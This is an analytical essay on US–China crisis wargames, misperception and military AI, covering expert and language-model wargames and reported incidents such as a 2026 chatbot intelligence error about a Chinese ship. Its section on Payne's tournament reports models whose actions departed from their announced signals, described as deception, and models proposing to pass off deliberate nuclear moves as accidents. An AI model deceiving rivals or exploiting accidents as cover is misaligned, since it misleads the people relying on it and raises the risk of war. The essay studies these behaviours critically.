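The American players thought the meaning of their carrier's movement was plain, and the Chinese response completely surprised them. If a government grounded its AI drones after a fatal malfunction, its rival might likewise misread the move and decide that the drones had gone back to base for protection or rearming. To avoid this, the government could explain the order in advance and put the drones where the rival could watch them.

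But an explanation might not be enough. In the simulations, both sides tended to assume that the other's actions were more deliberate and better coordinated than they were. Swaine adds that Chinese leaders are likely to treat American military movements as the most credible signals and to discount calming messages from diplomats. If Washington reported a malfunction while a carrier happened to be sailing toward the area, Beijing might give the carrier's movement more weight than the report. It could also discount messages sent through the new channel for incidents involving advanced AI. The two governments agreed to set up that channel in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

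Chinese players and PLA authors also suggested that an opponent's preparations for a strike could count as the first strike and so justify a forceful response. This would be dangerous if software started the preparations. Suppose a warning system wrongly detected incoming missiles and automatically ordered aircraft to disperse. The side that owned the system would see the dispersal as a precaution based on a false alarm, but its rival might think that war had begun.

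In another game, a Philippine coast guard vessel collided with a Chinese surveillance vessel, the two countries began fighting, and the United States eventually joined in. Swaine doesn't say which decisions led from the collision to the war. The players may have misread each other, or they may have understood each other and refused to back down. Telling which happened would require a record of what each side expected at each step.

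### How a facilitator could record a misreading

Such a record might look like this example, in which the scenario and numbers are invented. Before dawn, an uncrewed patrol boat belonging to Country A rams a supply ship belonging to Country B and kills two sailors. A's engineers suspect the navigation software but need two days to be sure. A's government announces that the boat malfunctioned and orders all boats of that type back to port. Ten American experts play A, and ten Chinese experts in another room play B.

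The facilitator asks each American to write down how likely B is to choose each of four responses, and averages the answers. Each Chinese player then picks a response without consulting the others.

| B's response | Average American prediction | Choices of the ten Chinese players |
|---|---|---|
| Protest and wait for an explanation | 60% | 3 (30%) |
| Demand to inspect the boat | 25% | 2 (20%) |
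| Seize one of A's boats before it reaches port | 10% | 5 (50%) |
| Attack the boats | 5% | 0 |

The Americans overestimated three of the responses, by 30, 5 and 5 percentage points, and underestimated seizure by 40, so they misplaced 40 points of probability in total. A facilitator could calculate this total for every move to see which ones the players predicted worst.

The facilitator would then ask the players for their reasons. Suppose the five who chose seizure say that A was taking the boats home to hide the evidence, while the Americans had meant the recall as proof of good faith. This friction point is precise enough for the two teams to take up at their next meeting, where they could discuss whether B would accept a recall if A left the damaged boat where it was.

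A large gap may mean that the Americans are bad at predicting anyone in a crisis, not just the Chinese. The facilitator could check this by asking them to predict what ten other Americans would do as Country B, and then having those ten play that role. If these predictions were just as inaccurate, nationality would probably not be the cause. Swapping the roles would also help, because any group might respond more forcefully when its own sailors had died.

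With so few players, chance also affects the results. Even if half of all Chinese experts would seize a boat, about a third of randomly chosen groups of ten would contain three or fewer who would, or seven or more. The facilitator would have to repeat the exercise with other groups before drawing a firm conclusion.

To test whether dialogue corrects misperceptions, the same players could discuss the results and then make predictions about a new scenario. If their error fell from 40 points to 20, they might have learned about each other or just become better at the game. A second group that played both scenarios without the discussion would help separate these explanations.

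### What joint games can miss

Mixed teams tend to reveal fewer misreadings because their members can correct each other before they act. If a Chinese expert had sat with the Americans who moved the carrier, the Americans would probably have heard how the move would look before they made it. They would have played better, but the record of moves would not have shown their mistake. Opposing teams can make such mistakes during the game, where organisers can see them. Organisers could keep some of the advantages of both designs by asking the members of a mixed team to write down their own plans and predictions before they talk to each other.

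Leaving the countries unnamed also has a drawback. It removes grievances, such as those a Japanese warship might provoke, and the history that affects whether China and the United States believe each other's explanations. Swaine notes that many Chinese people still think the United States deliberately bombed their embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident. A Chinese official who believed that would have reason to doubt an American claim about faulty software, but a player with no history to draw on would not. One solution would be to play the same accident twice, first with invented countries and then with real ones, and see whether the responses changed.

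A scenario that opens with an accident leaves out why the weapon was there, which some Chinese participants may regard as the main question. According to Swaine, Chinese officials tend to suspect that the United States wants crisis management so that it can continue the patrols and surveillance near China that, in their view, cause crises. They would rather discuss prevention. This disagreement has obstructed official talks, but unofficial talks have still covered crisis management in detail.

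The players are also a selected group, probably friendlier to the other country than many of their colleagues at home. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has kept its teams fairly consistent, and Chris Meserole said at the Brookings webinar that dinners and private conversations helped to build trust. After a dozen rounds, an American might be able to predict Lu's choices very well but not those of a Chinese naval commander.

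Experts in a crisis game also respond faster than governments do. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An academic playing a Chinese leader replies within the session, so the game leaves out a long silence that American officials might interpret as guilt or preparation to attack. A facilitator could include this silence by forbidding one team to communicate for several turns.

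Secrecy limits the games as well as the public's knowledge of them. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams warn that American–Chinese talks on AI risks could unintentionally reveal how capable a country's systems are, or spread knowledge of how to build dangerous ones. A retired officer who knows that a weapon often fails can't say so in front of foreigners. The players have to use invented failure rates, so the games can't correct false beliefs about the real ones.

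Published accounts of these exercises include no measurements of what players believed before and after. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) calls simulations of AI-related conflict an "especially valuable" part of unofficial talks but cites no results from them. Xiao Qian told the Brookings webinar that, in Xiao's personal view, the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts. That may well be true, but participants who learned nothing had less reason to keep attending or to speak at a public event.

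The organisers have answered some of these criticisms. Meserole defended the early secrecy, saying it took pressure off the participants and helped them trust each other, and he pointed out that the teams did publish later. Schneider admitted that her view of games was fairly optimistic, but said she used them to find the most dangerous futures and work out how to avoid them, not to forecast events. The players don't have to be typical of their governments for that purpose, because a plausible route to war is worth knowing about even if nobody can say how likely it is. But a claim that the two countries misperceive each other needs stronger evidence.

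Swaine said that in more than 15 years of talks with Chinese experts, participants sometimes followed the official line, but policy often left room for frank discussion. When someone departed from the official position, the others learned about possible debates inside that person's government. He was responding to critics who think unofficial talks are a waste of time because everyone simply defends their government. In a Brookings podcast of July 2026, R. David Edelman said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, so friendliness was not its aim. Ryan Hass added that progress had been uneven over seven years. Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others suddenly moved the work forward. Measuring results after any one round might therefore miss the benefit.

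The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. The official welcomed this, because an intelligence report would carry American views to the Chinese government faster. But players who expect such a report have a reason to act out the response they want the other government to expect, even if their own government would choose a different one.

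## Controlled wargames with human experts and with language models

When a joint game ends badly, nobody can tell whether the weapon, the scenario or the players caused the outcome. A single game can still influence policy. According to European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), a 1983 American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn American policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. But to find causes, researchers need many teams to play the same crisis with small, randomly assigned differences. If teams given different versions of a detail act differently by more than chance would explain, that detail is probably the reason.

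### An accident near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An earlier version of the study covered only 107 players. Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the Brookings–Tsinghua scenarios, was one of the researchers. The players came from universities, the armed forces, intelligence and government. Their nationalities varied, but the group leaned toward an American perspective, and all of them played American officials.

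The game is set in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Militia crews fire light weapons at an American helicopter, hurting nobody. The American commander holds fire but asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group. It can pick targets and fire by itself, or wait for a person to approve each shot. According to the briefing, it is 25 to 30 percent more effective when it fires by itself. It has passed all its tests, but no one has used it in a crisis.

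Each team advised the president, whose priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first move, the team chose rules for opening fire and decided how much to leave to the AI. The researchers randomly assigned teams to read that the AI had assessed threats correctly in either 70 to 85 percent or 95 to 99 percent of tests. They also randomly varied whether teams read that the crew had only basic training on the system or had trained thoroughly in very similar conditions.

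In the second move, the president used the system regardless of what each team had recommended, and three days later a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The researchers told the teams that the weapon had not performed as intended. They then assigned one of two Chinese responses at random. In one, American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and China moved to control the island's seas and airspace. In the other, China condemned the shooting and announced exercises but called for calm and withdrew its militia and coast guard boats.

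Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the teams chose. China's posture did.

A null result from 48 teams is weak evidence of no effect. If the researchers split the teams evenly, about 24 received each version of a fact. Suppose 50 percent of teams with the less accurate system would let it choose targets, compared with 70 percent of teams with the more accurate one. An experiment of this size would detect that difference only about three times in ten, so the experts may have paid some attention to accuracy.

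The gap in accuracy between the systems was large. A system at the bottom of the lower range misjudges 30 threats in 100, while one at the top of the higher range misjudges one. In the unofficial talks in Thailand, Americans had challenged a Chinese official who suggested a "75% safety level" for weapons. Yet in the wargame, experts with a mostly American outlook did not clearly treat a system with roughly that accuracy differently from a much better one. Safety level and accuracy are different measures, but the comparison suggests that what experts say about error rates in a meeting may not predict how they would act on those rates in a crisis.

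The effect of China's posture seems to support the older literature's emphasis on intentions, but the two versions differed in China's actions as well as its aims. A team could respond to a claim on Taiwan's airspace without any view of Xi's motives. The teams also learned those motives from American intelligence reports, so the experiment measured how experts respond to a particular Chinese posture, not how well they would recognise it.

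The teams also knew the shooting was a malfunction, since the weapon was their own. Nobody played China, which would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

### Washington experts as Chinese leaders

In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a version of the game from China's side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), an article for the American news site Vox, describes what it was like to take part. The players were congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties, meeting in a Washington conference room. They acted as vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised Xi.

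This time, a Chinese naval commander wanted to switch on an AI system to coordinate the fleet's defences. The system had been right 95 percent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group approved it on condition that a person gave the final order to fire. A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence warned that President Trump was close to an alliance with Taiwan that would put American troops on the island. Every group in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

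Americans who play Chinese leaders in a wargame may do what they would do as Americans, or they may act out the aggressive China they have read about. Either way, any misperceptions they have become part of the game, and no Chinese participant is there to correct them. In one of the older games that Michael Swaine described, Chinese players took the withdrawal of an American carrier as an escalation. Americans playing China would probably have seen it as a step back, and nobody would have discovered the misreading.

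So the groups' unanimous choice of a human in the loop is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would do, and better evidence of what people in Washington expect of them or would want for themselves. Chinese players might well make the same choice, given that nearly everyone in the Brookings–Tsinghua games stressed the need for a human in the loop. Researchers could test this by giving Chinese experts the same briefing and comparing the answers, and a large difference would suggest a misperception.

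*How AI could make wars go nuclear* calls the story a script, and the weapon misfired even though Keating's group had insisted on approving every shot. The game therefore doesn't show that human approval fails to prevent accidents. Fixing the accident in advance helps researchers because every group faces the same second move. But it leaves open how the shot could have happened with a person in charge of firing, which is the first thing a real American government would ask.

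### Early tests of language models

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. Models are cheap to run and can play the same crisis hundreds of times. Armed forces are also interested in using them as advisers, so the models' behaviour matters in its own right.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started much of this work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to Discover Magazine, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The models could send messages, build trade links, reduce their forces, buy weapons, invade or launch a nuclear attack. Several tended to escalate, sometimes as in an arms race. A single model played every country in each game, so the experiment couldn't show how one kind of decision-maker misreads another.

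Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people more directly. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing as their human experts, along with descriptions of the players, and told each model to simulate a whole team's discussion and decisions. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 matched how often the humans chose an action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

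GPT-3.5, the oldest model, thus came closest to the experts by this count, but the count treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 or GPT-4o to open fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire by itself. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels rose by 17 percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed no such increase, though they became less likely to hold fire until the other side shot first.

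In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them argue. The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but this made no statistically significant difference to what the teams did. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths much the same way is unlikely to capture differences between Chinese and American admirals.

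Some comparisons of aggression also depend on debatable labels. Lamparth and colleagues counted every option in the second move as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives, so a team that gathered foreign intelligence got a point for aggression. They acknowledged that the labels were subjective and used them only to compare players. By this measure, 94 percent of human teams that had acted aggressively in the first move were aggressive in the second, compared with 65 percent of those that had tried to calm things down. All three models repeated aggression at least as consistently as the human teams.

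Schneider said of her own tests of older models that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, she suspects that the training data are the cause. Writers describe wars at length and say less about crises that ended without war, so models have fewer examples of de-escalation to learn from.

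There is at least one counter-example, a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), in which one American team consisted of people and another relied on AI. The human team gave up Taiwan's outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu as indefensible, but it sent escorted ships through China's blockade and called China's attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the human team but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team, which was more cautious. One comparison can't establish a pattern, but it shows why a less aggressive adviser is not always safer, since caution can invite an attack if the rival is testing for weakness.

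In 2025, researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS gave several models short foreign-policy problems and varied the country asking for advice. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The researchers later also reported hawkish tendencies in the Chinese model DeepSeek, especially in scenarios involving Western countries. Anyone using such a model to play both sides of a crisis could mistake a bias in the software for a difference between the governments.

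### Three models in a nuclear crisis

These early studies mostly involved one or two decisions and no opponent who remembered what had happened before. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested longer contests. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the larger army and a leader known for taking risks. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

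On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next move. Finally, it announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The two sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 actions described only in words, to which Payne had given hidden values: −95 for complete surrender, 0 for a return to the positions before the crisis, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a full nuclear attack on cities.

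These values let Payne measure misjudgments. If a model forecast 100 and its rival chose 250, the error was +150. Averaging the errors without their signs shows how far off the forecasts were, and averaging them with their signs shows whether the model tended to expect too little or too much aggression. A model that guessed 100 points too low on one turn and 100 too high on the next would be off by 100 on average but have no bias. Payne measured mismatches between words and deeds similarly.

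| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of forecast error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Bias (positive: rival was more aggressive than forecast) | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Actions at least 50 points above the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
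| Actions at least 50 points below the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

The 50-point margin is lenient at the lower end of the scale, where limited sanctions are worth 20 points and a ground advance under sustained bombardment is worth 70. A model that announced the sanctions but ordered the advance would be at the edge of what Payne counts as matching its announcement. From 175 to 950 points, however, neighbouring actions are at least 75 points apart.

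Payne describes many of the mismatches between signals and actions as deception, and Claude's suggest it most strongly. When Claude's actions were below 200 points, they matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but between 200 and 500 they went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time. The matches at lower levels could have built trust that Claude then exploited, and some of its written reasoning refers to the advantages of surprise. But according to Payne's appendix, a rival saw a signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal could therefore affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the rival about the move it accompanied.

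The models' behaviour also depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly acted more mildly than it had threatened, and Gemini concluded that it was bluffing. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and followed through, and a simulated accident escalated it into full nuclear war.

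Gemini made the familiar mistake of assuming that a rival would behave under pressure as it had in calmer conditions. But Payne cannot be sure that the deadline alone caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also described graver dangers, such as an imminent first strike or the overthrow of the government. Lamparth and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning their three causes independently.

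At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic attack. Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it in only one of those cases. No model selected any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the rival de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

### Jervis's account of misperception

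Payne designed the games partly to see whether models make the errors that Robert Jervis found in leaders, and reports that they do. GPT-5.2 repeatedly expected more restraint than its opponents showed, which Payne compares to the optimism of governments before 1914. Gemini instead expected too much aggression, the error that Jervis thought more common among states, and Claude was close to neutral. Because the three models erred in different ways, the results would give some support to almost any theory of misperception.

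GPT-5.2 also appeared to assume that its rivals reasoned as it did. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and overlooked the possibility that Claude was doing it on purpose. American and Chinese players in Swaine's simulations tended to make the opposite mistake, seeing strategy in each other's actions where there was only confusion. A model with GPT-5.2's bias would therefore be a poor stand-in for these players.

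The accidents bear more directly on the central problem of military AI. When a model took an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with a more severe one, and it told only that model about the accident. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Some models treated them as an opportunity. Claude wrote that its own accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2 noted that its rival might now think it unpredictable. In theory, attackers can pass off deliberate attacks as accidents, and here models produced the idea without anyone suggesting it.

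Models also recognised escalation spirals but did not always de-escalate. In one game Claude concluded that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations, and it de-escalated. In another it described a dangerous spiral and then ordered several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would encourage every rival in the world. Believing a rival's threats also doesn't calm a crisis if each side responds by escalating first. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side considered the other highly credible, but they crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh.

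This reasoning only weakly supports Jervis's theory. Jervis is a standard writer on nuclear strategy, so the models were probably trained on his work and could use its vocabulary whether or not leaders think that way. The models' written reasons may also differ from whatever produced their choices. Payne tried to limit this problem by making each model write its assessment before choosing an action, but admits that the link between stated reasons and choices is uncertain, as it is with people.

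### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but think commentators have drawn the wrong lesson from it. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, and think games between language models provide data only about language models. They aren't surprised that the models escalated. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and little has been published on how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public documents learns mainly the exaggeration.

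Their last point also applies to human readers. A Chinese analyst who knows American nuclear policy only from official statements has a similarly one-sided sample, although the analyst can at least take into account why it is one-sided.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation in AI wargames comes more from the design of the games than from the models. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

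They ran each version only a few times, and they point out that Payne's models, unlike theirs, had goals and a fixed list of moves. They propose running a few hundred games with a single version of one model, varying the goals and the way of choosing moves separately. Repetition alone wouldn't correct a model's bias. They compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time.

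Payne's rules give their suspicion some support. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made a concession would normally lose territory. A threat to destroy cities also had little effect on territory until one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon, after which it counted in full. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne finds it puzzling that no model made even a symbolic concession, and suggests that training or fear for their reputation might explain it. The scoring is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns under the same rules without going beyond nuclear signalling.

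All these results may date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released newer models since Payne's tournament, and published tests of them in crisis games are hard to find. League and Dawson's article is from September 2026, but it doesn't name the models they used. GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline that results from one set of scenarios may not hold for another, let alone for another model.

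### Measuring what each side believes

Random assignment can separate causes, which the joint American–Chinese games have not done. But experts who play only one side, or who play an imagined adversary, cannot show what the real adversary believes, and neither can language models. League and Dawson found that AI players in their Napoleonic wars games always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing Beijing might likewise repeat what people have written about China. Prompting it in Chinese would change the material it draws on, and might make its answers more favourable to the government, but those answers would still come from public texts and would not show what Chinese leaders think.

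An experiment could test misperception more directly by having players respond to a rival's apparent accident. In the scenario, a rival's ship would fire on the players' patrol boat, and the rival would blame its software. Researchers could tell half the teams that the software had been right in 75 percent of tests and the other half that it had been right in 97 percent. Before choosing a response, each player would write down the probability that the rival had ordered the attack. If beliefs about reliability matter as much as theory suggests, players who read the lower figure should be more willing to accept that the attack was an accident. Stanford's experts showed no detectable response to such figures when the weapon was their own, so players may not respond to them here either.

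With American teams playing the United States and Chinese teams playing China, the researchers could also test whether the same explanation persuades one group more than the other. They would need far more than 48 teams to detect moderate differences between four groups. Panda and Reddie suggest using language models to check scenarios for inconsistencies and to draft the updates players receive between moves, which would make it cheaper to run the game many times. Recruiting enough Chinese players would be harder, particularly serving officers, who would have to tell foreign researchers how they might respond to an attack.

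## Incidents and near misses

In the spring of 2026, during its war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo. Most of the scenarios and games feature weapons that fire by mistake, but this chatbot controlled no weapon and instead gave officers a false belief about China that they nearly acted on.

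### The Chinese cargo ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report, circulated across the military, that a Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence only just before the planned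 operation. They found the mistake and called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, who did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage that attributes each claim.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
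| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

No government has confirmed the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said "I am not aware of the situation you mention", according to Wang Zhiyuan's commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026). The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the story, and the answer does not show whether the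 Chinese government knew at the time that American forces were preparing to board the ship.

Wang Zhiyuan's commentary says that the cargo was going to Iran and that a senior analyst stopped the operation after rereading the report. Both details have since become part of the story. But AFP noted that CNN had not given the ship's destination, and CNN credited unnamed "officials" with finding the mistake. Huxiu's summary of the commentary also dates the incident to September 2025, although the commentary, like CNN, places it in the spring of 2026. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Neither the ship nor the chatbot has been named.

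The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), by Brittiney V, who writes an opinionated newsletter, cites a Wall Street Journal story about a boarding that did take place. Late in 2025, American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and removed Chinese-made parts that officials believed were for Iran's missile program. They let the ship go, and no war followed. Boarding a Chinese ship and finding nothing would have been a more serious provocation, especially if anyone had died.

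Chinese leaders would not have known about the chatbot, and might have suspected that Washington had invented the nuclear cargo as a pretext for stopping Chinese trade. An American explanation about faulty software might not have persuaded them. The mistake could therefore have misled the Americans about the cargo and the Chinese about why the Americans came aboard.

### The chatbot's mistake and the people who believed it

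A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led the U.S. military to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. An analyst did not notice the mistake, and commanders treated the report as accurate.

Research on chatbot users suggests why the analyst might have missed it. A Wharton business school study described in Defense One (2026) found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results. Users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users makes people overconfident and reinforces what they already believe. If the analyst already suspected the ship and asked a leading question, the chatbot may have agreed. That is a guess, because nobody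 has published the question. Brittiney V guesses instead that a model given words such as "Iran", "China" and "nuclear" will tend toward the most dramatic story.

The commanders apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, since officials discovered this only when they examined the report. The report's familiar format made it look like the work of a trained analyst whose colleagues had checked it. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, but Schuler notes that the armed forces have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures.

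A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the format and the commanders' own suspicions could matter. Suppose a chatbot flags 90 percent of ships that carry nuclear components and 1 percent of those that don't. If only one Chinese ship in 10,000 carries such components, a flagged ship has about a 0.9 percent chance of carrying them. In wartime, a commander might put the chance for a suspicious ship at one in 100 before seeing the flag. The same flag then raises it to about 48 percent. If the commander also mistakes the chatbot's answer for a carefully checked report, with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 percent, the figure rises to about 90 percent.

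The chatbot is equally unreliable in all three calculations. The commander's suspicion raises the probability from negligible to about 50%, and the report's format then raises it to near certainty. A better chatbot would have given fewer false alarms, and a label saying that AI had identified the cargo would also have helped.

American intelligence agencies made a very similar mistake in 1993, although no chatbot was involved. They believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The Americans did not believe China's denials or President Jiang Zemin's assurances. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on credible intelligence.

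The *Yinhe* case shows that American officials could believe a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo long before AI could write such reports, and that asking Beijing may not correct the belief. But the dispute lasted long enough for the two governments to arrange an inspection in port. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Brittiney V, said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Speed may be what AI changed in 2026, though no public account gives the time between the analyst's question and the order to prepare a boarding.

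### Belgrade, 1999

The boarding party never set out, so the 2026 case cannot show how China would have responded to an American explanation. Three earlier crises, none of which involved AI, show how the two governments dealt with each other once people had died or an aircraft had crossed a border.

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Americans believed they were bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that an officer had estimated the headquarters' position from street addresses, using a method unsuited to the purpose. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. Another officer doubted the target and told colleagues,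 but the attack went ahead. In 2026, someone's doubts did stop an attack, apparently with little time to spare.

The Chinese government condemned the bombing as a barbaric act, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings with stones. Many Chinese could not believe that a military with such accurate weapons had used bad maps, so they suspected that the bombing was deliberate.

President Clinton apologised publicly within days. He also tried to telephone Jiang on a hotline the two governments had set up only a year earlier, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May. In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing to explain how the error occurred, and the Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded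 several others.

None of this settled the question of intent. The Americans learned within hours that they had hit the wrong building, but many Chinese people still think the attack was deliberate. On its 25th anniversary, in May 2024, Xi Jinping wrote in a Serbian newspaper that NATO had "flagrantly bombed" the embassy.

### Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members.

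China maintained that the American plane had suddenly turned into the fighter. The Americans said their slow propeller plane had been flying straight while the fighter made several dangerously close passes. They had complained about similar flying the previous December. American diplomats suspected that Chinese commanders had given their own leaders a misleading account of the collision. If so, leaders in Beijing, much like the American commanders in 2026, were relying on a report from below that they had no quick way to check.

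The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for about 12 hours the embassy could not get a substantive answer from anyone. American officials first saw the crew on the third night. China wanted a full apology, but Washington would not accept blame for the collision. On 11 April Prueher signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. China released the crew, and the disassembled aircraft was returned in July.

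The letter ended the crisis after 11 days without correcting anyone's belief about the collision. Each government could describe the wording to its own public as it liked. The collision also involved a real disagreement as well as misperception. China objected to American surveillance flights near its coast, the United States insisted on its right to make them, and both governments understood this.

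### The balloon, 2023

A Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, crossed Canada and then drifted over Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles. American officials believed China was using it to collect intelligence. China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, which the wind had blown off course. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina.

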